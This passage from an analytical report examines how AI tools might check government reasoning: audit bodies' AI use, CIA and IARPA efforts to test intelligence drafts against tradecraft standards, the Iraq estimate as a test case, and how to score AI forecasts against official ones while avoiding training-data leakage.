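| Concept induction | Draws themes from survey answers and expert discussions | Concept exploration |
| IT assistance | Sorts help-desk requests and answers questions on internal policy | Concept exploration |

Five of the ten are in operation, and none of those five assesses whether an agency's analysis is sound. Topic modelling comes closest, because GAO says it can help with audits of the regulatory review process. People who comment on a proposed rule often attack the cost-benefit analysis, and a tool that gathers those attacks would save an auditor a lot of reading, though the auditor would still have to work out who was right. GAO requires that a person review any AI-generated content that informs its audit work and that the content rest on verifiable sources.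 The list describes "potential benefits" and includes no measurements.

On 21 May 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the Audit Enforcement and Risk Oversight initiative, which uses AI to analyse at least five years of single audits across all 50 states. ChatGPT is one of the tools, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. HHS said it initially found that some states and grantees had left serious weaknesses in their internal controls uncorrected for five years or more, and that hundreds of grantees had not submitted audits. It can respond by withholding payments, disallowing costs or ending a grant.

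These findings differ in how much they depend on AI. An official needs only a list of due dates to see that an audit is two years late, but finding a weakness that has persisted for five years means recognising the same problem in five reports that may each word it differently. A language model is well suited to that, but it can match two problems that only sound alike, or overlook a sentence saying that the grantee fixed the earlier problem. HHS has not published how many of the matches its staff checked or how many proved wrong.

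Critics objected mainly to the people using the tool. They told the Associated Press that the administration had aimed most of its anti-fraud efforts at Democratic states and had at times attacked before gathering the facts. The administration had already admitted a major mistake in data it used to help justify a Medicaid fraud investigation in New York. Rob Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the AI itself "kind of beside the point" and said he did not trust the administration to use AI in a fair and nonpartisan way.

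When asked about safeguards against AI mistakes, Gustav Chiarello, the assistant secretary who runs the programme, said that officials were evaluating public reports rather than uncovering new information. This is a partial answer at best. Because the reports are public, a falsely accused state can point to the page that disproves the accusation. But a model can misread a public report as easily as a secret one, and the state would be making its case with federal money already at stake. Chiarello also did not address Weissman's complaint, since officials can use even an accurate tool for partisan ends if they act only on what it finds in some states. Outsiders could test for that if HHS published every match and what it did about each.

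A second HHS tool, the *AI Audit Resolution Assistant*, is for staff at the Health Resources and Services Administration, an HHS agency. According to its entry, it retrieves passages from single audits, summarises the findings and recommendations, and helps staff write the letters that formally close each case. An error in the summary could therefore affect an official decision.

### Why so few check the reasoning

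The table sets these cases side by side, with the kind of result that each body has made public.

| Body | What the AI works on | Stage | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Regulatory Policy Committee | Official reasoning | Experiment | Staff impressions |
| GAO | Single audits, public comments, other text | Five tools operational | None |
| HHS | Single audits | In use | Findings about grantees, no error rate |
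| India's national auditor | Inspection reports, accounts, payments | Rollout beginning | None for the language model |
| Kenya's audit office | Financial statements | Pilot | Time per task, no error rate |
| UK National Audit Office | Fraud risk, routine tests, board minutes | In use | Time savings, no figures |
| Norway's audit office | Police case records | Used in an audit | Better classification, no figures |

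On this evidence, checking official reasoning is the rarest use. Only one body in the table has tried it, and it did not think the tool was good enough. A few governments have come close. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation (2026) released a briefing from the previous year that lists regulatory assessments as an area in which to explore using AI, but the briefing describes only an intention. The British government built a tool to find reporting and consultation duties in the statute book, but according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), it does not indicate whether a duty is useful or unnecessary, so that judgement is left to officials.

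The count is somewhat biased. The OECD paper and the Egyptian survey both drew on audit institutions, which mainly examine public spending, so they were likely to find AI used for that purpose. The count also omits intelligence agencies, which have their own tools. And an auditor who pastes an impact assessment into a general assistant and asks for its weak points is checking official reasoning, but GAO's list would show this only as a "generative AI tool for staff". There may be a good deal of such use that no public list would show.

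Still, the gap is probably real, and the number of documents explains part of it. Kenya's auditors receive statements from 9,000 entities, and Chiarello complained that audit reports land "with a thud" and nobody acts on them. In those settings, even a mediocre tool finds things nobody would otherwise have looked for. The Regulatory Policy Committee had 77 submissions in a year and people to read every one. A tool there has the harder task of finding something an expert reader missed or saving that reader a lot of time.

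The lack of an agreed right answer probably matters more. Auditors can check whether a payment matches an invoice, so they can count a program's mistakes and improve it. But two competent economists can disagree about whether an assumption is defensible, and then nobody can say with confidence whether the AI's objection was a false alarm. The committee had this problem when it tried to decide how severe its tool should be, and it could only adjust the prompt until the drafts looked about right.

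The barriers that the OECD identifies, such as poor data, too little AI expertise and a lack of suitable training, explain less of the difference. They also hold back work on transactions, and messy data should cause more problems for a tool that reads payments from many departments than for one that reads a single finished document. Legal limits do not explain much either, since the National Audit Office was free to criticise the quality assurance behind the West Coast franchise competition.

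Mistakes also do more harm in checking an argument than in checking a payment. When a program wrongly flags a payment, an auditor looks at it and moves on without the public hearing of it, but a scrutiny body that publishes a mistaken objection to a minister's analysis gives the minister a reason to dismiss the next objection. A committee that ministers were openly considering abolishing had particular reason to be careful.

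## Can AI check intelligence assessments?

The CIA has announced plans for AI tools that will compare analysts' drafts with written standards of reasoning. Few audit bodies have tried using AI this way. The agency will use the tools on the kind of government analysis that outsiders find hardest to check.

### Why outsiders cannot repeat the work

Secrecy removes most of what made the Delaware comparison possible. An intelligence assessment cites reports that only cleared readers can open, and it may describe a human source in vague terms to protect their identity. An outsider can't follow the citations or rerun the analysis. Even inside an agency, staff normally see only the secrets they need for their work, so an AI checker that could search everything would create a security risk.

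People may also find out late, or never, whether an assessment was right. If analysts warn that a foreign leader intends to invade a neighbour and no invasion follows, they may have been wrong, or the leader may have changed his mind because somebody acted on the warning. Inspectors could settle whether the 2002 judgement about Iraq's weapons was right only because an invasion let them search the whole country.

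Most checking therefore happens inside the agencies. Each one evaluates its own products, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them all, reviews hundreds more and reports the results to Congress every year. An ombuds also hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. ODNI uses a rating scale for its reviews, but *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) reports that the document describing the scale did not appear to be public. Anyone outside government who wants to build a checker has to work from the standards themselves.

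### The American standards

Those standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 203. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces them to the faulty Iraq estimate, after which Congress ordered ODNI to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. ODNI issued the directive in 2007 and has amended it since. The 2015 text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources of intelligence. Analysis must also meet nine standards of "tradecraft", the working methods of the profession.

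| Tradecraft standard | What analysts must do | What a language model can test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | Whether the description is there and fits the cited reports |
| Uncertainty | State likelihood and confidence, and explain the doubts | Whether the wording follows the rules and the doubts have reasons |
| Information and judgement | Separate reported information from assumptions and conclusions | Whether a reader can tell which is which |
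| Alternatives | Assess plausible rival explanations | Whether the draft works through any |
| Relevance | Address what the findings imply for the people who will use them | Whether the draft discusses implications |
| Argument | Lead with the main message, support it, and acknowledge contrary information | Contradictions and unsupported steps |
| Change | Explain how judgements differ from earlier ones | Unexplained differences, if the model has the earlier products |
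| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgements possible, including difficult ones | Whether a claim is specific enough to score later |
| Visuals | Use charts, maps and tables where they help | Whether a chart matches its data |

The uncertainty standard is the easiest to automate because it specifies which words to use. Analysts who express a likelihood must choose from set terms, each tied to a range: almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), roughly even chance (45–55%), likely (55–80%), very likely (80–95%) and almost certain (95–99%). They may instead use a second set of terms, from "remote" to "nearly certain", that covers the same ranges. Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgment, based on the strength of the evidence and reasoning, but not in the same sentence as a likelihood. A simple program could catch violations such as "We have high confidence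 that an attack is likely".

A language model can also test whether the stated likelihoods fit together. For example, a draft might call it likely that a country has bought centrifuge parts, likely that it has hired the engineers to assemble them, and therefore likely that it has both. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true and neither depends on the other, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, or roughly even. The conclusion could still be right, because the two claims may tend to be true together, in which case the chance of both could be as high as 70%. A good finding would include a request for the analyst to explain the connection.

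A model checking a draft against the sourcing standard can use the cited reports to notice that the draft calls a source "reliable" when the original report said that nobody had verified his access. It can't tell from those reports whether the source is lying, because a careful liar produces consistent reports, and a draft that quotes them accurately will pass. Exposing him takes other evidence, such as an interview, an intercepted call or a second source who really is independent. A model also can't tell from the text whether the judgement is right, since a well-argued assessment with honest probabilities can still be wrong and a sloppy one can be right by luck.

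Political independence is even harder to test. A model can flag loaded language, but an analyst can shape a judgement to please a minister and write it in neutral prose. People also disagree about what counts as bias. In February, the CIA (2026) retracted or substantially revised 19 products for failing to meet standards of tradecraft and political independence. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had selected them from hundreds of reports from the past decade. An internal review led by the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, reached the same conclusion.

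The agency released redacted versions of three of them, on women in violent white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. Its announcement did not identify the passages that broke the standards, so a reader can't tell whether the fault was in the evidence, the wording or the choice of subject. An AI checker could improve on that by quoting the offending sentences. But its instructions would come from the same leadership, and whoever wrote them could interpret "independent of political consideration" in many ways.

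### The CIA's AI "coworkers"

Ellis said on 9 April 2026 that the CIA will build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms within a couple of years. He was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* quotes him as saying that the tools won't do analysts' thinking but will help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and "compare drafts against tradecraft standards". This comparison would be a form of AI checking, though the tools may have helped write the drafts they check.

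Ellis described all of this as future work. In the published accounts, he gave no accuracy figures and did not say which of the nine standards the tools would test. Defense One reported that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects last year, but that figure is little help in judging these tools. It covers everything from translation to processing large datasets, and reports differ on whether the CIA was running the projects or only testing them.

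Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Published accounts differ on how much people contributed, and none quotes him on that point. The host's summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, called the report "AI-assisted". Politico's article, reproduced in full in Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), called it "autonomous". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relayed Politico's story, called it "fully autonomous". Eight days after the speech, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said no human had been involved. The claim seems to have grown stronger as it was retold, so "AI-generated" is about as much as the evidence supports.

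His quoted remarks about the role of humans concern the agency's plans, not that report. According to Simple News Channel, he said the CIA would ensure that "human beings are the ones making key decisions". Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* also mentions keeping humans "looped into the process", but that is the reporter's paraphrase and refers to the AI coworkers.

It is unclear whether the report was an assessment. *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026), an attendee's account, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the branch that runs human spies and mainly passes on what sources have told it. Nobody else has confirmed this, but if the attendee is right, the AI may have written up collected information without judging what it meant.

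Ellis's superior, Ratcliffe (2026), said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* that the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", though people would still decide which path to follow. This approach works well for translation software, whose mistakes soon show, but it is harder to apply to intelligence judgements because the agency may wait years to learn whether one was right.

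### A grammar checker for evidence

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has a more ambitious programme called REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online). It aims to build a tool that works like a grammar checker but comments on evidence and reasoning. While an analyst writes, the tool should find relevant evidence that the draft overlooks, including evidence against its conclusion. It should also help the analyst see which explanation has the strongest support, but it is not meant to write the report.

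A standards check can establish that a draft mentions contrary information, while REASON is supposed to find information the draft left out. REASON therefore depends much more on what it can search, and an analyst working on a closely held subject may get suggestions drawn only from less secret records.

IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), which introduced the programme, said that research would take nearly four years and that success was not guaranteed, though the programme manager, Steven Rieber, thought the chances were very good. Proposals were due in May 2023, so the work would run into 2027 on that timetable. IARPA's *REASON* page lists dozens of organisations that presented themselves as possible participants, but no winners or results.

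IARPA plans to have a separate team test the systems, which is better than relying on the developers' claims. The team is meant to find out whether the tools help analysts find valuable evidence, spot weak reasoning and write better reports. None of these improvements would directly show that the analysts' judgements prove correct more often. Expert graders may prefer a report with more sources and more alternatives even if its main conclusion is just as wrong.

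### When AI also helps to write the draft

A tool that helps draft judgements also changes the reasoning that the standards are supposed to govern. One argument from inside the profession draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking happens across people, tools and records as well as in individual heads. Analysts reach judgements by questioning each other, sharing information and arguing. If a language model suggests how to frame a problem at the start, it influences everything that follows, and the analyst may not notice because the model never dictated a conclusion. The same model can influence many analysts in this way, across many assessments.

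On this view, the risks go beyond occasional invented facts. Models tend to offer mainstream interpretations, which works against the dissent that the standards are meant to encourage. Their fluent, confident explanations can give both writer and reader the impression of understanding. Junior analysts may also learn less if they ask a model instead of talking through their questions with a mentor. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, would make these problems worse under time pressure.

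The proposed remedies are fairly practical:

- Analysts would mark what the AI contributed and record the prompts they used.
- Agencies would keep devil's advocates and other formal methods of dissent.
- Analysts would use several models alongside their own judgement and learn how the models fail.
- Reviewers would use audit logs to trace mistaken assessments back to the AI's contribution.

The argument is plausible but mostly theoretical. It includes no measurements of analysts' work before and after they adopted AI. A model told to argue against the draft might also widen the discussion. Using several models is a weaker safeguard if they share the same errors. Ellis also wants the CIA to have several suppliers, but his stated reason is to stop any one company from limiting what the agency does.

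McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, wrote his proposal during a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center. It describes what two of the tradecraft standards would require of a generative AI tool. To separate information from judgement, the tool would have to cite its sources, quote them exactly where it relies on their wording, and keep interpretation out of its account of the facts. His example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool could report those actions as facts, but it should say "the subject drove evasively" only if it gives grounds for that characterisation, such as a source that describes how people evade surveillance. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion.

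For the standard on alternatives, the tool would have to offer a plausible rival explanation, state its assumptions, and explain why it is less persuasive than the main judgement. McMahon chose these two standards because they suit a simple trial with sample documents, but he reports no trial. An Air Force intelligence unit, still looking for a method, posed the question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. The unit pointed out that a model can give different answers to identical inputs and invent its sources, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did either.

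McMahon also drafts an amendment to the directive, under which analysts who use generative AI would have to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He proposes a standing working group on AI and the standards, and an exercise in which one committee imagines how agencies will use an AI tool and another works out how that use could lead to an intelligence failure.

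The amendment's main purpose is to make clear who is accountable, and it does that. It would be hard to enforce, because an analyst who has absorbed the model's reasoning can explain it well and sincerely believe it is their own. McMahon recognises part of this problem. He cites studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgement replace their own, and he notes that analysts may not know whether somebody used AI to produce the material they are reading.

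### The 2002 Iraq estimate

The Iraq estimate is a good test case for these ideas because two official inquiries examined it in detail. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004, and a presidential commission reported in March 2005. Directive 203 did not exist when the agencies wrote the estimate, but a reader can still ask what a check against the directive would have found.

The agencies stated as fact that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons" and listed this among their high-confidence judgements. In the same summary, they admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes. A language model could have flagged the two passages from their wording alone, for the drafters to reconcile. The Senate committee later found that most of the major judgements overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. It also criticised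 "layering", in which analysts build one judgement on another without carrying the doubts forward. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive judgements can expose that error, but only if the analysts have stated them.

A checker with access to the underlying reports could have found more. As IARPA recounts, the commission concluded that virtually all the intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities came from one man, codenamed Curveball, who was a fabricator. He was the source of almost a hundred reports, which can look like a lot of evidence if they aren't grouped by source. The commission also found that the estimate used a second source on the mobile facilities after the Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled him a fabricator in a notice. Software can easily compare every citation with a list of such notices, which is tedious for a person to do.

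Neither check would have shown that Curveball was lying. The foreign intelligence service that handled him would not give American officers direct access. Some officials had doubts about him, but evidence of his fabrications did not reach policymakers. An AI checker could have raised those doubts only if someone had written them down somewhere it was allowed to search.

Some errors came from how the agencies had collected the evidence. Analysts saw more tanker trucks in satellite pictures of suspected chemical sites and took this as a sign of activity. The commission found that the agencies had been photographing the sites more often, which could account for much of the increase. A checker that compared the draft with the pictures would have confirmed the claim, because detecting the problem required the satellites' schedule.

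On nuclear weapons, the estimate would have passed a simple check for alternative explanations. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its disagreement with the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department's experts correctly disputed the claim that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The tubes were for rockets. Most readers still accepted the wrong explanation, although the estimate also included the correct one.

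No agency dissented from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. It was a reasonable judgement, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden a biological programme from inspectors until 1995. It was also very hard to refute, because analysts could treat missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. A checker applying the standard on alternatives could have reported that the estimate never seriously considered that Iraq might have no stockpiles. It could also have prompted the analysts to say what discovery would change their minds, since the directive calls for such indicators.

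But a reviewer in 2002 would probably have dismissed that objection as a false alarm, because every agency and most foreign services believed the weapons existed. A language model trained on the public writing of the time would have reflected the same belief, so it might have raised the alternative and then rated it implausible.

Testing a current model on the declassified estimate can't settle the matter, because the model's training text includes two decades of commentary on what went wrong. Congress demanded the standards because of this failure, so they also reflect hindsight and fit its mistakes. A fairer test would use old assessments that never became public and whose outcomes the agencies now know, so only the agencies can run it.

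## Can AI forecasts test official forecasts?

Forecasts differ from most government analysis because anyone can eventually compare them with what happened. AI can measure the accuracy of an institution's past forecasts by looking up the outcomes. It can also make a rival forecast on an open question, such as next year's inflation, for ministers to compare with the official one before they act.

Scoring old forecasts is mostly record-keeping, so the AI system needs data on the outcomes but doesn't have to be good at prediction. A rival forecast is useful only if the system predicts well. Anyone who measures that skill on past events has to make sure that the system has no information about the outcomes.

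Even a good rival forecast doesn't show that officials are wrong. If officials expect 2% inflation and the AI expects 3%, the next step is to find the assumption that explains the gap. Language models can help by writing out their reasons, but Xu, Tang and colleagues point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) that these reasons don't always support the final number.

### Scoring a probability

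The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Suppose officials put the chance of a recession next year at 20% and an AI system puts it at 40%. If there is a recession, the officials score 0.64 on that question and the AI system scores 0.36. If there isn't, the officials score 0.04 and the AI system scores 0.16.

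| | Officials (20%) | AI (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recession happens | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| No recession | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |

If the recession happens, the AI gets the better score, but this is very weak evidence that it forecasts better. Suppose the true chance was 40%, as the AI forecast. There was still a 60% chance of no recession, in which case the officials would have scored better.

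Over many questions, forecasters score best by reporting the probabilities they believe. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, and the second is due to luck, which no forecaster can remove. In the recession example, the AI's expected score is 0.24 and the officials' is 0.28. On a single question, the typical error from luck is about five times the AI's lead of 0.04. After 100 such questions, it would still be about 0.02, or half the lead.

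Real differences between good forecasters are often smaller than that. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that a test needs about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an edge of 0.02, and roughly four times as many for an edge of 0.01. A department that made ten yes-or-no forecasts a year would take 35 years to reach 350. It would need longer still because the calculation assumes the questions are independent, and one recession can upset the forecasts for growth, unemployment, tax receipts and the deficit at once.

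A score also needs a baseline. If 30% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster can score 0.21 by saying 30% every time, without knowing anything about the individual questions. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur, but they don't show which events are more likely than others. A better forecaster would tell the questions apart. For example, correctly giving half of them a 10% chance and the other half 50% would lower the score to 0.17.

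Many official forecasts are single numbers, such as 2.1% growth, so a checker has to measure how far they miss on average. A range with a probability is more informative. If a budget office gives a two-in-three chance that growth will fall between 1% and 3%, a checker can see whether growth lands inside such ranges about two-thirds of the time.

### How well AI systems forecast now

Three years ago language models were poor forecasters. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a three-month tournament with 843 participants on Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-4's forecasts were not significantly more accurate than answering 50% to every question.

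Pooling forecasts from several models improved accuracy. In a 2024 study by Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and others, the combined forecasts of twelve models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from those of 925 people. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Predict the Future* explains that the errors of individual models partly cancel out, as they do in a human crowd, though less so when the models make the same mistakes. But the study had only 31 questions, so it could have missed a fairly large difference in skill.

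The same year, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced ForecastBench, which keeps adding questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In early results, superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121. The best models scored about 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on some of the questions, and 0.136 when they couldn't.

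The Forecasting Research Institute, which built ForecastBench, published an analysis in July 2026 suggesting that AI systems had matched superforecasters on an evolving set of questions, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This is a high standard, since a 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

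On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, with people third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, yet it beat the systems of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. If one person can build such a system in his spare time for that much money, a parliamentary committee could also afford a decent forecaster.

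The cup is weaker evidence than the headline suggests, because luck plays a part in who wins a single season, the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions cover only about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the British startup Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasts that look years ahead, although AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test. Budget offices and central banks make many of their most important forecasts that far ahead.

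Results with real money are mixed. Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models money to trade on prediction markets for 57 days. People on these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that all six models lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, but that losses on Polymarket averaged only 1.1%. Hindustan Times describes a company whose AI had made 6% on Kalshi since June, and a developer who had turned $35 into $1.94 million. Successful traders are the ones who get written about, so these gains can't show how the typical AI trader does. The losses don't prove bad forecasting either, since a trader with accurate probabilities can still lose by betting too much or at the wrong moment.

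Other recent results look worse for AI, mainly because the models had less information. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 past Polymarket questions without letting them search for news. On the later questions, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, not far below the 0.216 a constant forecast would have scored. The newer Claude models did no better than the older ones. This test measures how well a model can guess from its training alone, but a government that wanted a rival forecast would have no reason to stop the model from reading the news. The study also didn't compare the models with experts or market prices.

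The accuracy of AI forecasts depends on preparation as well as access to information. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of whether 404 large company mergers would go through. They used a version of the Brier score that gives failed mergers as much weight as the far more common successful ones. General models scored between 0.201 and 0.259, slightly worse than the 0.199 that the researchers derived from share prices. Their own system, which used twelve research programs to read the documents and a model trained on 1,244 earlier deals, scored 0.151. The test used past deals, so it does not prove how the system would perform live. But it suggests that pasting a budget into a general assistant and asking for a number is a poor way to get a rival forecast. However, no budget office has anything like 1,244 comparable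 forecasts to learn from.

Market prices also explain some of the differences, because a model that can see the market's probability can copy it and get the market's score. A model can copy an official forecast in the same way, and its agreement with that forecast is then worthless as a check. It is safer to ask for one forecast before the model sees the official figure and another afterwards, and to record both. The second may well be more accurate. Jajal and colleagues cite an AI system that did worse than market prices on its own but beat them when its forecasts were combined with the prices.

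The type of question may matter most for government. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* criticises ForecastBench for asking only yes-or-no questions and for not testing how well forecasters revise their views as news arrives or decide what to ask. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to stress these gaps, but they are real. Official forecasts of growth and inflation are numbers that extend a long series of earlier numbers. Xu and colleagues find no established evidence that language models extend such series more accurately than specialised statistical models. They cite one study in which researchers removed the language model from several forecasting systems and accuracy stayed the same or improved. A language model is more likely to help by reading information that isn't yet reflected in the statistics, such as policy announcements and company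 filings.

AI is now a credible rival at forecasting whether a bill will pass by the summer or whether oil will cost more than $80 in three months, but nobody has shown that it is one at forecasting the deficit ten years ahead.

### When the model already knows the answer

Researchers would like to test AI on past forecasts because the outcomes are already known. However, information from after the forecast date can get into the test, a problem called leakage. Xu and colleagues distinguish leakage through the inputs, when the material given to the model includes later facts, from leakage through training, when the model learned the outcome from its training data.

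Later information can leak into the AI's inputs even when the researcher sets a date limit on searches. Websites edit old pages, news outlets update their stories, and search services add live information to the results. Jajal and colleagues left out news feeds and the open web for this reason. Statistical offices also revise their first estimates of growth, sometimes years later, so a test that uses the revised figures gives the AI better data than the officials had.

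Leakage through training is harder to prevent. US inflation rose to about 9% in mid-2022, well above what most official forecasters had expected in early 2021. Any model trained since then has had many explanations of that rise in its training data. If it is told that the date is January 2021 and asked to forecast next year's inflation, it may produce a high number and a supporting argument about supply chains from memory. Limiting the documents the model can consult doesn't prevent this, as Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *GPS-BENCH* about their own test on past policies. Instructing a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't reproduce real ignorance either, according to a study cited by Li and colleagues.

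Some AI startups improve their forecasters by replaying old questions with snapshots of past data, which Hindustan Times describes as wiping the bot's memory. But the underlying model still retains what it learned in training, so the method is sound only for events that happened after that training ended.

Claims that AI would have beaten an official forecast of growth or inflation deserve little weight if the model was trained on data from after the forecast date. Li and colleagues note that Lopez-Lira and others analysed this problem for economic forecasting in 2025. They described it as non-identification, because nobody can tell from the score alone whether the model predicted the result or recalled it. A model old enough to have no training data on the 2022 inflation would avoid the problem, but it would be far weaker than current ones. The person running the test would also still know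 what happened, and might choose the questions or data accordingly.

Researchers can look for signs of leakage by comparing a model's accuracy on events shortly before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If accuracy drops sharply at the cutoff, the earlier success probably came from memory. Gürdal and Torul (2026) used this method on 15 models, measuring their agreement with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions. Some model families performed well on propositions from after their cutoff, but the pattern differed between families. The models also did worse on propositions that divided the economists, which are likely the ones where a government most wants a second opinion.

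The exact cutoff matters a lot in such comparisons. Li and colleagues treat any question resolved from 30 June 2025 as new to all their models, but by the dates they list, training for three of the four Claude models continued past that day. Those models may therefore have seen the answers to some of the questions. This probably made little difference, since the same models scored slightly worse on the questions from before 2025, where memory should have helped them most.

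A live test avoids all this. The AI makes its forecast now, and somebody records it with a date and checks it once the outcome is known. *Foresight Arena* adds a safeguard against cheating. Each forecaster first publishes a coded fingerprint of its predictions and reveals the predictions themselves after the deadline, so competitors can't copy them and the forecaster can't change them. Live testing is practical for next year's inflation, but a forecast of the national debt in 2036 would take too long to check.

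### Contradictions

Some forecasting errors can be found before the outcome is known. Suppose an AI system gives a 40% chance that inflation will exceed 2% next year and, when asked separately, a 55% chance that it will exceed 3%. Inflation can't exceed 3% without also exceeding 2%, so the second probability can't be higher than the first, and at least one of them is wrong.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) checks forecasts against three rules. The chance of an event and the chance of its not happening must add up to 100%. The chances of a set of outcomes of which exactly one will occur, such as inflation below 1%, from 1% to 3%, and above 3%, must also add up to 100%. And a broader event, like inflation above 2%, must be at least as likely as a narrower one that it includes. AI forecasters often break these rules, partly because they answer each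 question separately and nothing makes the answers consistent.

Finding a contradiction is easier than repairing it. Suppose the system gives an 80% chance that the deficit will rise and, in a separate answer, a 50% chance that it won't. These add up to 130%, and subtracting 15 points from each would bring the total to 100%, leaving 65% and 35%. But if the deficit then rises, the squared error is 0.12 for the repaired forecast, compared with 0.04 for the original 80%. The repair made the good answer less accurate to compensate for an error in the bad one. A better approach is to find out which answer had better evidence.

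Yuan and colleagues built a system to reduce contradictions between related forecasts. GPT-5.1, with access to a news search, first made forecasts on nearly 1,600 ForecastBench questions. A smaller model trained for the purpose then read each forecast together with related ones and the reasoning behind them all, and adjusted the numbers. Contradictions fell by between 82% and 90%, depending on the kind, and the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the written reasoning, most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. A language model that was asked to reconcile the forecasts without this training removed every contradiction but made the score about 4% worse.

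A checker can run the same tests on official forecasts. Economic growth is roughly the growth in hours worked plus the growth in output per hour. An office that forecasts 2% growth, with 0.5% from hours and 1% from output per hour, must still explain the other half a percentage point. Departments can also contradict each other, for example if the finance ministry assumes that wages will rise by 3% and the pensions ministry assumes 4%. Finding these inconsistencies requires comparing many tables, but no exceptional forecasting skill.

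Forecasts can easily be consistent without being informative. A forecaster who puts a 50% chance on a recession and 50% on no recession every year breaks no consistency rule, but the forecasts don't show which years a recession is more likely.

### Scoring predictions in prose

The Economist, a British weekly, used AI in 2026 to audit the predictions in its leaders, which are unsigned opinion articles. Feedbagel's *The Economist uses AI to audit the accuracy of its own predictions* summarises the exercise and mentions a chart of the magazine's accuracy from 2000 to 2026. The summary does not explain how the AI judged whether predictions were right, which is the hard part of auditing opinion articles.

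According to *Prediction*, a blog post by the novelist Arnon Grunberg, a magazine said at the end of April that oil traders were in "la-la land" for thinking that prices would fall to $88 by the end of the year. Brent later fell to just over $70, and the magazine admitted its mistake. To give the prediction a Brier score, an AI has to decide what probability "la-la land" stands for. If it means a 5% chance that prices would fall to $88, the score is 0.90. If it means 25%, the score is 0.56. Both readings are reasonable, so an auditor who chooses between them after seeing the price has a lot of room to be lenient or harsh. American intelligence analysts have less trouble with this because their standards tie each probability term to a range of percentages.

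Forecasts that say something "could" happen are harder to check, because they are compatible with its not happening. Feedbagel's summary mentions one from 1999, which said that oil could fall to a very low price. The AI has to either treat such a statement as a prediction with a probability or leave it out, and a generous rule for leaving statements out would improve any forecaster's record.

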